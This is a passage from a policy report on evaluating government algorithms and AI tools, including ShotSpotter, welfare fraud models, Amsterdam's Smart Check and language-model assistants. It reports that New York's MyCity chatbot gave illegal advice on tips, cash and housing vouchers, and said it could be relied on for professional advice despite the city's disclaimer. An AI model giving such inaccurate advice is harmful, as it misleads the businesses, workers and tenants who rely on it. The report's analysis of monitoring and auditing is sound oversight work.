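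The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, used a broader definition of a confirmed alert. It counted an alert as confirmed if police found a gun, ballistic evidence, video, a witness or a victim, made an arrest on the spot, or had a 911 call reporting the shooting. In the eight months the auditors sampled, police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts.

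The supplier, SoundThinking, rejects both measures. Its paper *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* treats the alert itself, with its recording, time and location, as evidence of gunfire. It puts the false-positive rate at 0.5% across all customers, citing the firm Edgeworth Analytics. In a letter to the comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) objected that a shooter may pick up the casings or use a revolver, which doesn't eject them, and that witnesses may refuse to talk.

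| | Chicago's inspector general | New York's comptroller | SoundThinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | A police record of a likely gun crime | Physical evidence, video, a witness, a victim, an arrest or a 911 call | The alert itself, unless there was no gunfire |
| Result | 9.1% of all alerts; 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome | 8–20%, depending on the month | 0.5% false |

SoundThinking is right that an unconfirmed alert isn't necessarily false. In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%), judged 47 (5%) unfounded, and could not confirm or rule out the other 771. The share of alerts that were correct that month could therefore be anywhere from 13% to 95%.

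But the company's definition comes close to assuming that alerts are correct. If an alert counts as proof of gunfire, it is false only when police show that nobody fired, which they can seldom do. Even so, New York's officers judged alerts unfounded ten times as often as the company's figure implies. SoundThinking sent the comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts in which it says anyone can hear gunfire, but it chose the recordings. Having independent listeners judge a random sample instead, mixed with known gunshots and fireworks, would narrow the range considerably at little cost.

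New York's contract measured something else again. It required a score of at least 90% on

$$\frac{\text{alerts sent}}{\text{alerts sent} + \text{shootings missed} + \text{shootings wrongly dismissed}}$$

This measure resembles recall, but its numerator counts every alert, including false ones. In Manhattan in January 2022, the company sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two, for a score of 84%. Another 78 false alerts about fireworks would have raised the score to 90%. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* criticises the contract for giving the company a significant incentive to over-report. SoundThinking argues that officers would soon stop trusting a system that sent them on pointless calls. That risk may restrain the company, but the contract shouldn't have to depend on it to prevent over-reporting.

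### What the sensors add

To tell whether the sensors save lives or reduce shootings, a city has to know what the police would have done without them, which even a perfect count of true alerts would not show. The New York audit provides a little of this evidence. Of the 122 shootings confirmed in June 2023, 33 (27%) had no matching 911 call, so without the sensors police might not have learned of them. For the other 89, the benefit depends on whether the alert brought officers sooner or to a more exact location.

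Police reached the scene 1 minute 38 seconds faster after an alert than after a 911 call about shots fired outdoors. The police department had defended the system partly on speed but had not made this comparison itself. It pointed out that the real gain may be larger because people hesitate before they call. The two sets of incidents may also differ in ways that affect how fast police arrive.

A city can compare districts with and without gunshot sensors on outcomes recorded in both, such as whether people with gunshot wounds survive. In its letter, SoundThinking called a proper comparison of response times "an unachievable feat", since most gunfire never leads to a 911 call, and nobody can measure the response to a shooting that police never heard about.

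Chicago installed the sensors district by district, which allowed Topper and Ferrazares (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, to study whether ShotSpotter delayed responses to 911 calls, a question neither audit covered. Officers who answer an alert are not available for other calls. The paper's 2024 draft estimated that, with ShotSpotter in place, dispatch to 911 calls was 23% slower and officers arrived 13% later. ShotSpotter's records don't include the people who waited longer, so monitoring the alerts could not have revealed the delays.

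Evidence on the main purpose is mixed. The Chicago Office of Inspector General cites a study of 68 large counties that found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests, and a St. Louis study that found no significant reduction in crime. Figures for a whole county could easily hide an effect in the few neighbourhoods with sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* cites a University of Chicago Crime Lab estimate that ShotSpotter helps save about 85 gunshot victims a year in Chicago. The city had 692 fatal shootings in 2020, so the system would be preventing roughly one death in nine. An effect that large would justify many unconfirmed alerts, and a comparison between districts would have a fair chance of detecting it.

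### Why REACH VET is hard to judge

McCarthy and colleagues evaluated REACH VET, the veterans' suicide-prevention programme, and found fewer non-fatal attempts but no association with deaths. The lack of an association with deaths doesn't show that the programme fails to save lives.

About one flagged patient in 2,000 dies by suicide. Suppose the programme prevented a fifth of these deaths, which would be a major success. The Veterans Health Administration would need more than 550,000 patients in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect in a trial. Enrolling them would take over 13 years at 6,800 flags a month, even if the model never flagged the same patient twice. Following each patient for longer would record more deaths and shorten the wait, but a study of ordinary size could still miss a valuable effect.

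Non-fatal attempts are more common, so a study can detect a change in them sooner. But they are a less reliable measure, because patients who see clinicians more often may have more of their attempts recorded. This would make the programme look less effective than it is.

The evaluation also measures the combined effect of the model and the clinicians' outreach. If attempts fell because somebody called, a simpler way of choosing whom to call might have worked as well. Withholding calls from the patients at highest risk to measure the calls' effect would be hard to defend. The agency could instead offer calls to a random half of the patients just below the cutoff, whom the programme does not currently flag. Nobody would lose help they now receive, though the result might not hold for patients at higher risk.

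### How often to repeat an evaluation

None of these studies establishes a fixed interval for repeating an evaluation. An evaluation measures the effect of a particular model on particular staff, with the help available at the time, so a change in any of these can make the evaluation out of date. A retrained model needs new evidence even if its accuracy has improved, because the Colorado results suggest that the benefit came from how workers used the score. A programme that has lost half its caseworkers also needs new evidence, even if the model is the same.

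A tool's effects can also change while everything appears stable. Grimon and Mills call for longer evaluations because a tool may gradually affect workers' skills and who stays in the job. They found no benefit for children who entered the trial in its last quarter, probably because little time was left to observe hospital visits, but a fading effect would produce the same result. When the trial ended, the county made scores available for all families, which removed the comparison that could have distinguished these explanations.

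Keeping a tenth of households without scores would have let the county continue comparing households with and without them. But with such an uneven split, the county would have needed almost four years to get evidence as precise as the trial produced in 17 months. Smaller agencies could pool their cases or run a new, evenly split trial whenever they replace the model. Between trials, they can track a measure closer to the system's purpose than accuracy, such as how often investigators find existing injuries, and evaluate the system again if that measure shows a sustained change.

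An agency can also evaluate a system before renewing its contract, if it starts early enough. Chicago extended its ShotSpotter contract in December 2020, eight months before the inspector general published the figures on alerts. New York had used the sensors since 2015, yet in June 2024 its police department told the comptroller that an evaluation before the December renewal was "not feasible". The auditors replied that almost six months remained. Six months is enough time to judge a sample of recordings, but probably not to find out whether the system saves lives. A city that wants to know that by the renewal date has to plan the comparison when it signs the contract.

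## What changes when the system is a language model?

Gunshot alerts and risk scores have a fixed form, so an agency can count them and compare at least some of them with what happened. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, writes text in reply to whatever a user types. Agencies can check that text in several ways, but each misses important errors. In two well-documented public deployments, reporters and inspectors exposed the problems.

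Generative AI is spreading quickly in the federal government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 11 federal agencies had 32 uses of it in 2023 and 282 in 2024, although for 84 of the 282, the agencies had only documented a need.

### How it differs from a scoring tool

Suppose the invented benefits agency adds an assistant that answers claimants' questions. A claimant asks whether she can keep her benefit if she takes a job for ten hours a week. The fraud model can only flag a claim or not, but the assistant can give any number of answers. Every sentence of an answer might be accurate and the answer might still leave out her duty to report the new income, and two experienced officials could disagree about whether that answer is acceptable. They can at least look up the rule for a legal question, whereas a summary of a long case file has no single correct version to check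 it against.

Two claimants may type the same words into a language model and get different answers. The model may also change. The fraud model stays the same until someone retrains it, but an agency that rents a language model often accesses it through a general name that the supplier can redirect to a newer version.

Staff may also use tools that the agency didn't provide. New York City requires its agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. According to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026), at least one agency and four mayoral offices reported using ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails and thinking up interview questions. These reports include only the tools that offices know about and disclose. If an official pastes a claimant's file into a chatbot on a personal phone, the agency has no record of the question or the answer.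 OMB requires federal agencies to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI, but a policy can only forbid this kind of use, not detect it.

### How much do the answers vary?

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured the variation on a task simple enough to score. She had GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions into 21 policy topics. Members of parliament had put the questions to the British prime minister between 1997 and 2008, and human coders had already labelled each one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is well behind current models, so the accuracy figures are probably out of date. Yorke also took about 60 questions from nearly every topic, so rare topics count for more than they would in ordinary use.

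She compared eight ways of setting up the same model. In the default, the model received a description of each topic, a coding rule and six worked examples. In others, it received no examples, had to reason step by step before answering, or was told the historical period. A government department could reasonably have chosen any of them.

Their accuracy ranged from 68.2% to 70.3%, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. Yorke's counts divide the 1,199 questions with complete results as follows:

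| Result across the eight setups | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All match the human coders | 717 | 59.8% |
| All agree on a label that differs from the human one | 191 | 15.9% |
| Some match the human coders | 215 | 17.9% |
| None match, and the setups disagree with each other | 76 | 6.3% |

The 191 questions are a problem for any agency that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. If an agency saved staff time by running several setups and having a person check only the questions on which the setups disagree, the reviewer would see 291 questions and miss these 191, which account for more than half of the default setup's mismatches. Leaving out the disputed questions also raises the default's accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any labels.

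A model's label can differ from the human coders' without being wrong. In 2006, a member of parliament asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis. The human coders and five model setups filed the question under law and crime, while three setups chose social welfare, and both labels are defensible.

Yorke also tested a rule for deciding which outputs a person should review. It flagged any output with a score below 0.99, where the score is the probability the model gave to a topic code at one point in its output. In the default setup, the rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and the rest were 83.6% accurate. With step-by-step reasoning, it flagged only 0.9%, and the rest were 68.7% accurate, barely better than the 68.5% for all outputs. The rule therefore caught about two-thirds of the mismatches in the default setup but under 2%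 with step-by-step reasoning. Across all eight setups, it flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs.

Part of this gap may come from how Yorke extracted the score. When the model reasons first, the score may come from a point before the model has settled on a label, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an agency could easily extract the score the same way and end up with a review step that sends almost no cases to a human.

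The default setup gave different answers even when rerun unchanged. Yorke reran it five times at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels. The other setups differed from the default on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. However, she did the reruns five months after the main experiment and used the model's general name, so OpenAI may have updated the model in between. She can't separate the effect of the setup from the effect of time, and an agency that uses a general name has the same problem.

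The same five topics were the most common in every setup, so a department that wanted a rough picture of parliament's interests could have used any setup. But the top two topics swapped places in three setups, which would mislead anyone who relied on the ranking. These results come from one task and one model, and Yorke had kept labels and scores for only eight of her original 17 setups.

### Four ways to check the answers

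The simplest check is for the agency to ask the model a fixed set of questions on a schedule and compare its replies with approved answers. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, does something similar for USAi, its platform of chat models for federal staff. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes how GSA reruns a set of tests on leading models, partly to learn whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

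A weekly test can reveal a supplier's update within days, but it has to allow for ordinary variation. At the rate labels changed in Yorke's rerun, about six in a set of 200 would change in a normal week. The agency should also ask each question several times. If the assistant gets a question wrong one time in five, asking it once has an 80% chance of missing the fault, while asking it five times has a 33% chance.

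Fixed test questions cover only what officials thought to ask, whereas real claimants leave out facts, misspell words and ask follow-up questions. A supplier that has seen the questions can also tune its model to pass. Under OMB's guidance on buying AI, as GAO summarises it, agencies should keep their test data from the supplier and make it as similar as possible to real use. Officials also need to update the approved answers when the law changes, or the test will favour an outdated assistant over a correct one.

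Reading a random sample of real conversations avoids relying on invented questions, but serious errors may be too rare to appear in the sample. If reviewers read 300 conversations and find no serious error, the true rate could still be 1%. At 50,000 conversations a month, 500 people would get bad advice. Reviewers also have to look up the rule each time, because a language model's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. As with fraud checks, the agency can sample some areas more heavily, such as topics where a wrong answer costs people money.

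A review of sampled outputs also needs a pass mark. Yorke cites a UK government testing framework that uses the example of reviewers finding more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If 42 out of 50 outputs (84%) are acceptable, the assistant passes, although the true share could be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. An 80% standard may be fine for first drafts of emails, but it is far too low for advice about the law.

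A second language model can grade every conversation, which people can't. Suppose 2% of the assistant's answers contain a serious error, and the grader fails 90% of these but also 5% of the good answers. Out of 10,000 answers it fails 670, of which 180 are really bad. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the grader fails 840, an increase of only a quarter. The agency can estimate the true error rate as

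$$e = \frac{g - f}{r - f}$$

where $g$ is the share of all answers that the grader fails, $r$ is its recall and $f$ is the share of good answers that it fails. With $g$ = 6.7% this gives 2%, and with $g$ = 8.4% it gives 4%. But the formula is very sensitive. If the grader really fails 6% of good answers and the agency believes it is 5%, a true error rate below 1% will look like 2%. People therefore have to grade a sample themselves to measure $r$ and $f$, and repeat this whenever either model changes.

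The grader may also make the same mistakes as the assistant. Yorke's eight setups agreed with each other more than with the human coders, and a grader built on the same model would probably have approved many of the 191 unanimous mismatches. A grader built on another supplier's model might do better. Giving the grader the text of the relevant rule to check the answer against should also help.

User reports cost little to collect and could come from any conversation, but they depend on users noticing mistakes, and people ask an assistant because they don't know the answer. Users are also less likely to complain about an answer they like. If the benefits assistant wrongly tells a claimant that she need not report her new earnings, she has no reason to object until the agency demands the money back, and by then she may not connect the debt with the chat.

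### What UK and EU documents ask for

Yorke also analysed 37 documents, 19 from UK bodies and 18 from EU ones, that set requirements or give guidance on AI in public services. Both sets call for testing, monitoring and human review where the stakes are high, but mostly let organisations choose the measures and pass marks. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but doesn't specify how closely repeated runs should agree. A guide from six national audit offices recommends running the same prompt several times, but sets no common measure of agreement. Neither set consistently calls for organisations to report errors that several setups share, and the passages Yorke examined don't address the effect of leaving out disputed cases.

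The UK documents mainly call for public bodies to check their own use. The AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers, but a public body may be both if it builds a tool on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name. The UK's template for public transparency records lets public bodies leave the specification blank for some off-the-shelf models, so an outsider trying to repeat a test might not know which model to use.

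Leaving the choice of standard to each organisation is reasonable, because exploratory research and benefit advice need different standards. Yorke accepts this, but wants organisations to justify their choices in a short record that includes the model version, the setup, any excluded cases and the rule for human review. She hasn't tested whether such a record would improve anything, and her analysis covers what the documents require, not what public bodies do.

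### New York City's business chatbot

In October 2023, New York City released a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It was part of MyCity, an overhaul of the city's online services, and ran on Microsoft's AI service. In March 2024, the commissioner for small business services said at a public panel that the chatbot had "garnered trust".

On 29 March 2024, two news organisations, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that New York City's AI chatbot was giving illegal advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the chatbot's answers said businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. These were basic questions with settled answers,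 so testing the chatbot on a few dozen such rules before launch could have exposed the problem.

Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and promised to fix it. The city added a warning not to use the responses as legal or professional advice, but when reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it said yes. A tenant lawyer had also asked it about withholding rent. Reporters repeated his exact question twice and got two answers very different from the one he had received. They suspected that the city was changing the chatbot, but outsiders can't easily tell a repair from ordinary variation.

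A city spokesperson told Engadget that the site had given thousands of people "timely, accurate answers" and had a feedback option (*NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, 2024). The number of accurate answers means little without the number of wrong ones. The feedback option was also a poor safeguard against errors that favor the user. An employer who reads that he may keep his waiters' tips is unlikely to complain, and the waiters never see the conversation.

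The city later improved some answers and seemed to restrict what the chatbot would discuss. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the press reports and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that its "beta test has ended". The test had lasted more than two years, including 22 months after the first report of illegal advice.

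In 2025, the City Council passed a law creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools and handle public complaints about them. The office was due by June 2026, and the budget includes $1.4 million for six staff, but City & State found no sign of it in July. In August, state auditors found that the city had only partially implemented their 2023 recommendations on government use of AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*).

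### Chat tools in veterans' health care

Anyone with a browser could at least see MyCity's errors. The VA lets its staff use two general-purpose chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, with patient information. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) found that the department could not measure how widely staff used them for clinical work and had only indirect signs. A discussion site about VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days, and staff had shared 135 prompts, or written instructions for the tools, in an internal app. Inspectors classed 79 of these as clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The VA doesn't centrally evaluate such prompts or the resulting output.

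The VA was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts notes for the medical record. It classed the scribe as high-impact and applied the required safeguards, including monitoring. Most of the clinical prompts to the chat tools had a similar purpose, but the VA did not class those tools as high-impact, so the safeguards did not apply. In April the department completed its inventory answers for 90 high-impact uses, but those answers do not cover how safely clinicians use the chat tools.

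VA leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and stressed that users are responsible for how they use them. Inspectors rightly rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text that can go into a patient's record. OMB's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucratic requirements did give the leaders' approach some support. Writing an impact assessment for every prompt would also be impractical, but the VA could have sampled finished notes instead.

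The VA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 incident reports a year, but inspectors who searched it for any mention of AI found none. The reporting form had no category for AI. The VA's patient safety centre had asked for one in 2025, but the Defense Health Agency, which shares the system, had made no formal decision. The VA also had no way to identify records that staff had written with AI.

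A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety here, as it is with the FDA's database of device problems. Inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documentation that found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, 44% of it serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If that rate applies to each sentence and errors occur independently, about one in eight 20-sentence notes would contain invented content that serious before a clinician checked it. The VA's tools may do better or worse, and clinicians will catch some of the errors. But it is hard to believe that a large health system would have no AI-related problems.

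The VA Office of Inspector General first warned the department of a potential patient safety risk in January 2026 (*Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The VA then began to involve its patient safety centre, which plans to add an AI category to the reporting system. The VA agreed with two of the three recommendations in the June report and agreed in principle with the third, which is to define permissible clinical uses. It expects to finish all three by April 2027, 15 months after the first warning.

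During the review, neither chat tool could search the web, so their information was not current. The VA has since turned on web search in Copilot Chat. This should make some answers more up to date, but it also lets the tool draw on unreliable pages, so earlier tests are no longer a good guide to how it performs.

Inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents. They used structured prompts that colleagues had reviewed, and checked the output against the original material. Clinicians could do much the same, although checking a summary against a long record takes up some of the time the tool saves.

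### What an agency can demand from its supplier

An agency can run many of these checks only if its contract allows them. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies and found that several lacked useful contract terms. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for example, bought a generative AI tool to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage. To meet its deadlines, FEMA used an existing contract that limited the AI terms it could add, so it couldn't require the supplier to test the tool after the contract began. FEMA has since retired the tool.

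Suppliers can also add AI that an agency did not request. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot to it. Such additions give agencies new features faster, but GAO warns that an agency without contract terms on AI risks unexpected costs and drift. Officials on Maven, a military system that looks for possible targets in images, found they could not hold suppliers accountable because the early contracts had no clear requirements. They are adding performance measures to later contracts.

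In its guidance, OMB tells agencies to include contract terms on data ownership, privacy, testing and dependence on a single supplier. For a language model, the contract should also commit the supplier to a dated version of the model and to giving notice before replacing it. The agency could then run its test questions on both versions before switching, much as four US health systems ran Epic's old and new sepsis models on the same patients. The agency also needs access to the conversation logs, since it can't sample records that only the supplier holds. If the model can take actions, such as changing a claimant's address, the logs should include those too.

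A small city has little power to obtain such terms from a large technology company. GSA has more because it buys for the whole federal government. Its USAi contract language sets out who owns the data and limits suppliers' access to conversations. Smaller buyers could copy clauses that work, but GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from its AI purchases. All four agreed to start. Until they do, new buyers will probably have to figure out how to buy AI on their own, as some officials told GAO they had.

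## Does finding a fault lead to repair and earn public trust?

Test results and contract terms help only if somebody acts on them. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal continued for years after insiders had identified the fault, but such scandals may make governments look worse at repair than they usually are. Amsterdam, the Netherlands Court of Audit and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) all ran planned checks, although campaigners and members of parliament had to press the DWP to publish its results. Amsterdam stopped its system within months, while the Court's audits and the DWP's analysis led mostly to promises. There is much less proof that repairs worked than that faults existed.

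### From an alarm to a correction

Suppose the invented benefits agency's control chart shows that precision has dropped from 14% to 10%. A named official has to receive the alarm and be accountable for the response. That official needs a limit, set in advance, at which the agency must act, because once the figures are in, people can always find a reason to wait another month. She also needs the power to suspend the system, even if managers with savings targets object, and a fallback, such as the old manual process, so that claims are still checked and paid.

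After engineers change the model, the agency has to test it again on new cases and for all the groups it cares about, not just the one whose results revealed the fault. It should then review the decisions it made while the fault was present, because a better model does not help claimants whom the old one wrongly flagged. Michigan reviewed its past fraud findings, but only after years of harm and under political pressure.

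### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the model scored each application on 15 features, which did not include sex or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

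The city first had to decide what counted as bias. These figures are for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

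The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth. No adjustment could have made all four equal. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data needed investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones. If the second measure were equal for both groups, the third would still differ, because it divides the same share of wrong flags by the share of applicants who didn't need investigation, which is smaller for non-Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

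The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined those it flagged. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. This planned check found the bias before the model had affected anyone.

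To correct the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, the city retrained the model. Among applications that had needed investigation, the city gave more weight to those from applicants with a Western nationality and less to the rest. It did the reverse for applications that had needed no investigation. The gap almost disappeared.

From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened every incoming application, and its bias reversed. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city also investigated more people, but the investigations were barely more likely than before to find a problem. In late November, the city announced it would shelve the pilot.

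Amsterdam did better on the steps above than most governments in this report. It had promised in its public register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for its citizens, and it did. But the retrained model passed its test and then failed in use, which should worry any agency that plans to fix a model and check the fix on old records.

The city could have learned more from the pilot by leaving a random tenth of applications to caseworkers for comparison. Caseworkers, too, were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, but because the model replaced them completely that summer, nobody can tell whether they would have done better on the same applications. Lighthouse Reports also gives no margins of error, and in a three-month pilot, chance may explain part of the reversal.

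### The Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines whether the government spends money properly and carries out its policies well. Its *Understanding algorithms* (2021) concluded that ministers needed to scrutinise complex algorithms more closely, and set out a framework for auditing them. The Court then applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine public bodies and reported in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that only three met all the basic requirements. It deliberately looked for risky and influential systems, so the result doesn't show how often algorithms across the Dutch government fall short.

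Many of the faults lay in how organisations managed the algorithms. Six of the nine bodies did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced theirs without agreeing who was responsible for what, so they had not taken the first step of naming an owner. The identity data office could not check for itself whether its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly. The police did not check for bias in the Criminality Anticipation System (CAS), which they used to forecast where and when incidents were likely.

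The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. On CAS, the minister responsible told the lower house of parliament that she had asked the police to tighten their procedures for recording bias checks. That only partly answers the Court's complaint that there was too little checking to tell whether the selection criteria were discriminatory, because better records help only if the police do the checks.

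The police also rejected one of the findings. The Court had faulted them under the general privacy regulation, but they had concluded that the law on police data did not require a privacy impact assessment for CAS, according to a further answer the Tweede Kamer published in 2022. An agency can easily dismiss a finding if it and the auditor apply different rules, so they need to agree on the rules before the audit. NL Times reports that the police have since discontinued CAS, but that doesn't prove the audit was the reason.

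The Court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed 70 organisations but did not retest the nine algorithms. The organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not weighed the risks of more than half of these, and for many the government did not know whether the system worked as intended. Only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms, although 167 were still experiments. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, much as US agencies can avoid safeguards by deciding a use is not high-impact.

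In February 2026, the probation service became another Dutch public body in trouble over its algorithms, as Dutch News reported in *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). The 2022 audit may well have improved the algorithms it covered, but it did not lead the rest of the government to check its own systems.

### The DWP's fraud model

People who claim universal credit can ask for an advance before their first payment. Since 2021, the DWP has used a machine learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent, which staff then approve or refuse. The process has some good safeguards. Staff do not see the risk score or know whether the model flagged a case, so they can't simply defer to it. They also receive a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, so the DWP can learn something about the fraud that the model misses.

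The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), compares how often the model referred people in different groups and how often staff then refused the advance. The DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused the advance. A figure of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
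|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were correct only a little more than half as often. The DWP admitted that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and promised to retrain it and repeat the analysis. It kept the model running in the meantime, arguing that a person makes every decision, that honest claimants wait only a day longer, and that concerns about discrimination were minimal.

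The DWP uses an odd standard for a good result, in which a group passes if both of its figures are above 1 or both are below it. Couples therefore pass, even though the model referred them almost as often as single claimants and was right about them only a quarter as often. This suggests the model refers too many couples. It isn't proof, since a few very obvious frauds among single claimants could raise their figure, but the DWP's standard should not have counted it as a good result.

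Amsterdam would have judged the result for nationality more harshly. Referrals of non-UK nationals were about as likely to be correct as those of UK nationals, so the model must also have wrongly referred non-UK nationals at least 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Amsterdam retrained its first model because of smaller gaps than that.

The DWP also can't test for most kinds of discrimination. Age was the only legally protected characteristic in the assessment, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions on the others. Amnesty International told Parliament that the DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination. Researchers studying US tax audits dealt with a similar gap by estimating race from names and neighbourhoods, so the problem may be solvable.

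Outsiders also cannot work out the model's precision, the share of its referrals that turn out to be fraudulent. The DWP reports that this share is 2.9 times as high as in a random sample of requests, but publishes neither rate. They could be 29% and 10%, or 2.9% and 1%. In the second case, about 97 of every 100 people the model refers would not have committed fraud.

A transparency record from December 2025, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, names the head of the DWP's risk and intelligence service as the model's owner. In it, the DWP commits to retraining the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. The published version gives no figure for a significant drop and sets no level at which the DWP must suspend the model. If staff refuse someone an advance, that person can use the ordinary appeal process, but the DWP has not promised to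 review past referrals.

Repair has been slow. An internal analysis in February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The public promise to retrain came 17 months later. In April 2026, Trendall reported in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026) that details of the retraining were still to come, in an "effectiveness assessment" due that year. The DWP wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about that assessment in July, and the committee published the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) in September. A convincing retest would recalculate the table above for requests made after the retraining.

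The DWP is also extending the method. *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose which universal credit claims staff should review. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the DWP's own analyses also found disparities in several pilot tools.

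### Does oversight earn trust?

Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, said of the DWP's model that "without the public's trust, government is doomed to fail in this area". Neither the DWP's assessment nor the published account of Smart Check measures whether openness won the public's trust, though many officials believe it will.

Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients about Smart Check, and their reaction is the closest thing to evidence on public trust. Lighthouse Reports says that the council sharply criticised the project even though the city had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI. One council can't represent the whole public, but people assessed by a system may object to its purpose, and an audit of its accuracy won't change that. The pilot's results later gave some support to the council's criticism.

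Public trust can reflect a system's quality only if people find out how good the system is. New York's small business commissioner vouched that the public trusted the city's chatbot the same month reporters exposed the chatbot's illegal advice.

A survey experiment could test whether oversight helps people tell good systems from bad ones. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of four descriptions of a fraud-detection model: it is accurate, it is accurate and has passed an audit, it makes many mistakes, or it makes many mistakes and an agency has "reviewed" it. If mentioning a review raised trust in the bad model as much as in the good one, it would be raising trust without helping people tell them apart. If half of people trusted a model without a review, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point rise in trust.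 They would need about twice as many to detect a five-point difference between the rise for the good model and the rise for the bad one. Answers about an imaginary model may still not predict what people do when their own benefits are at stake.

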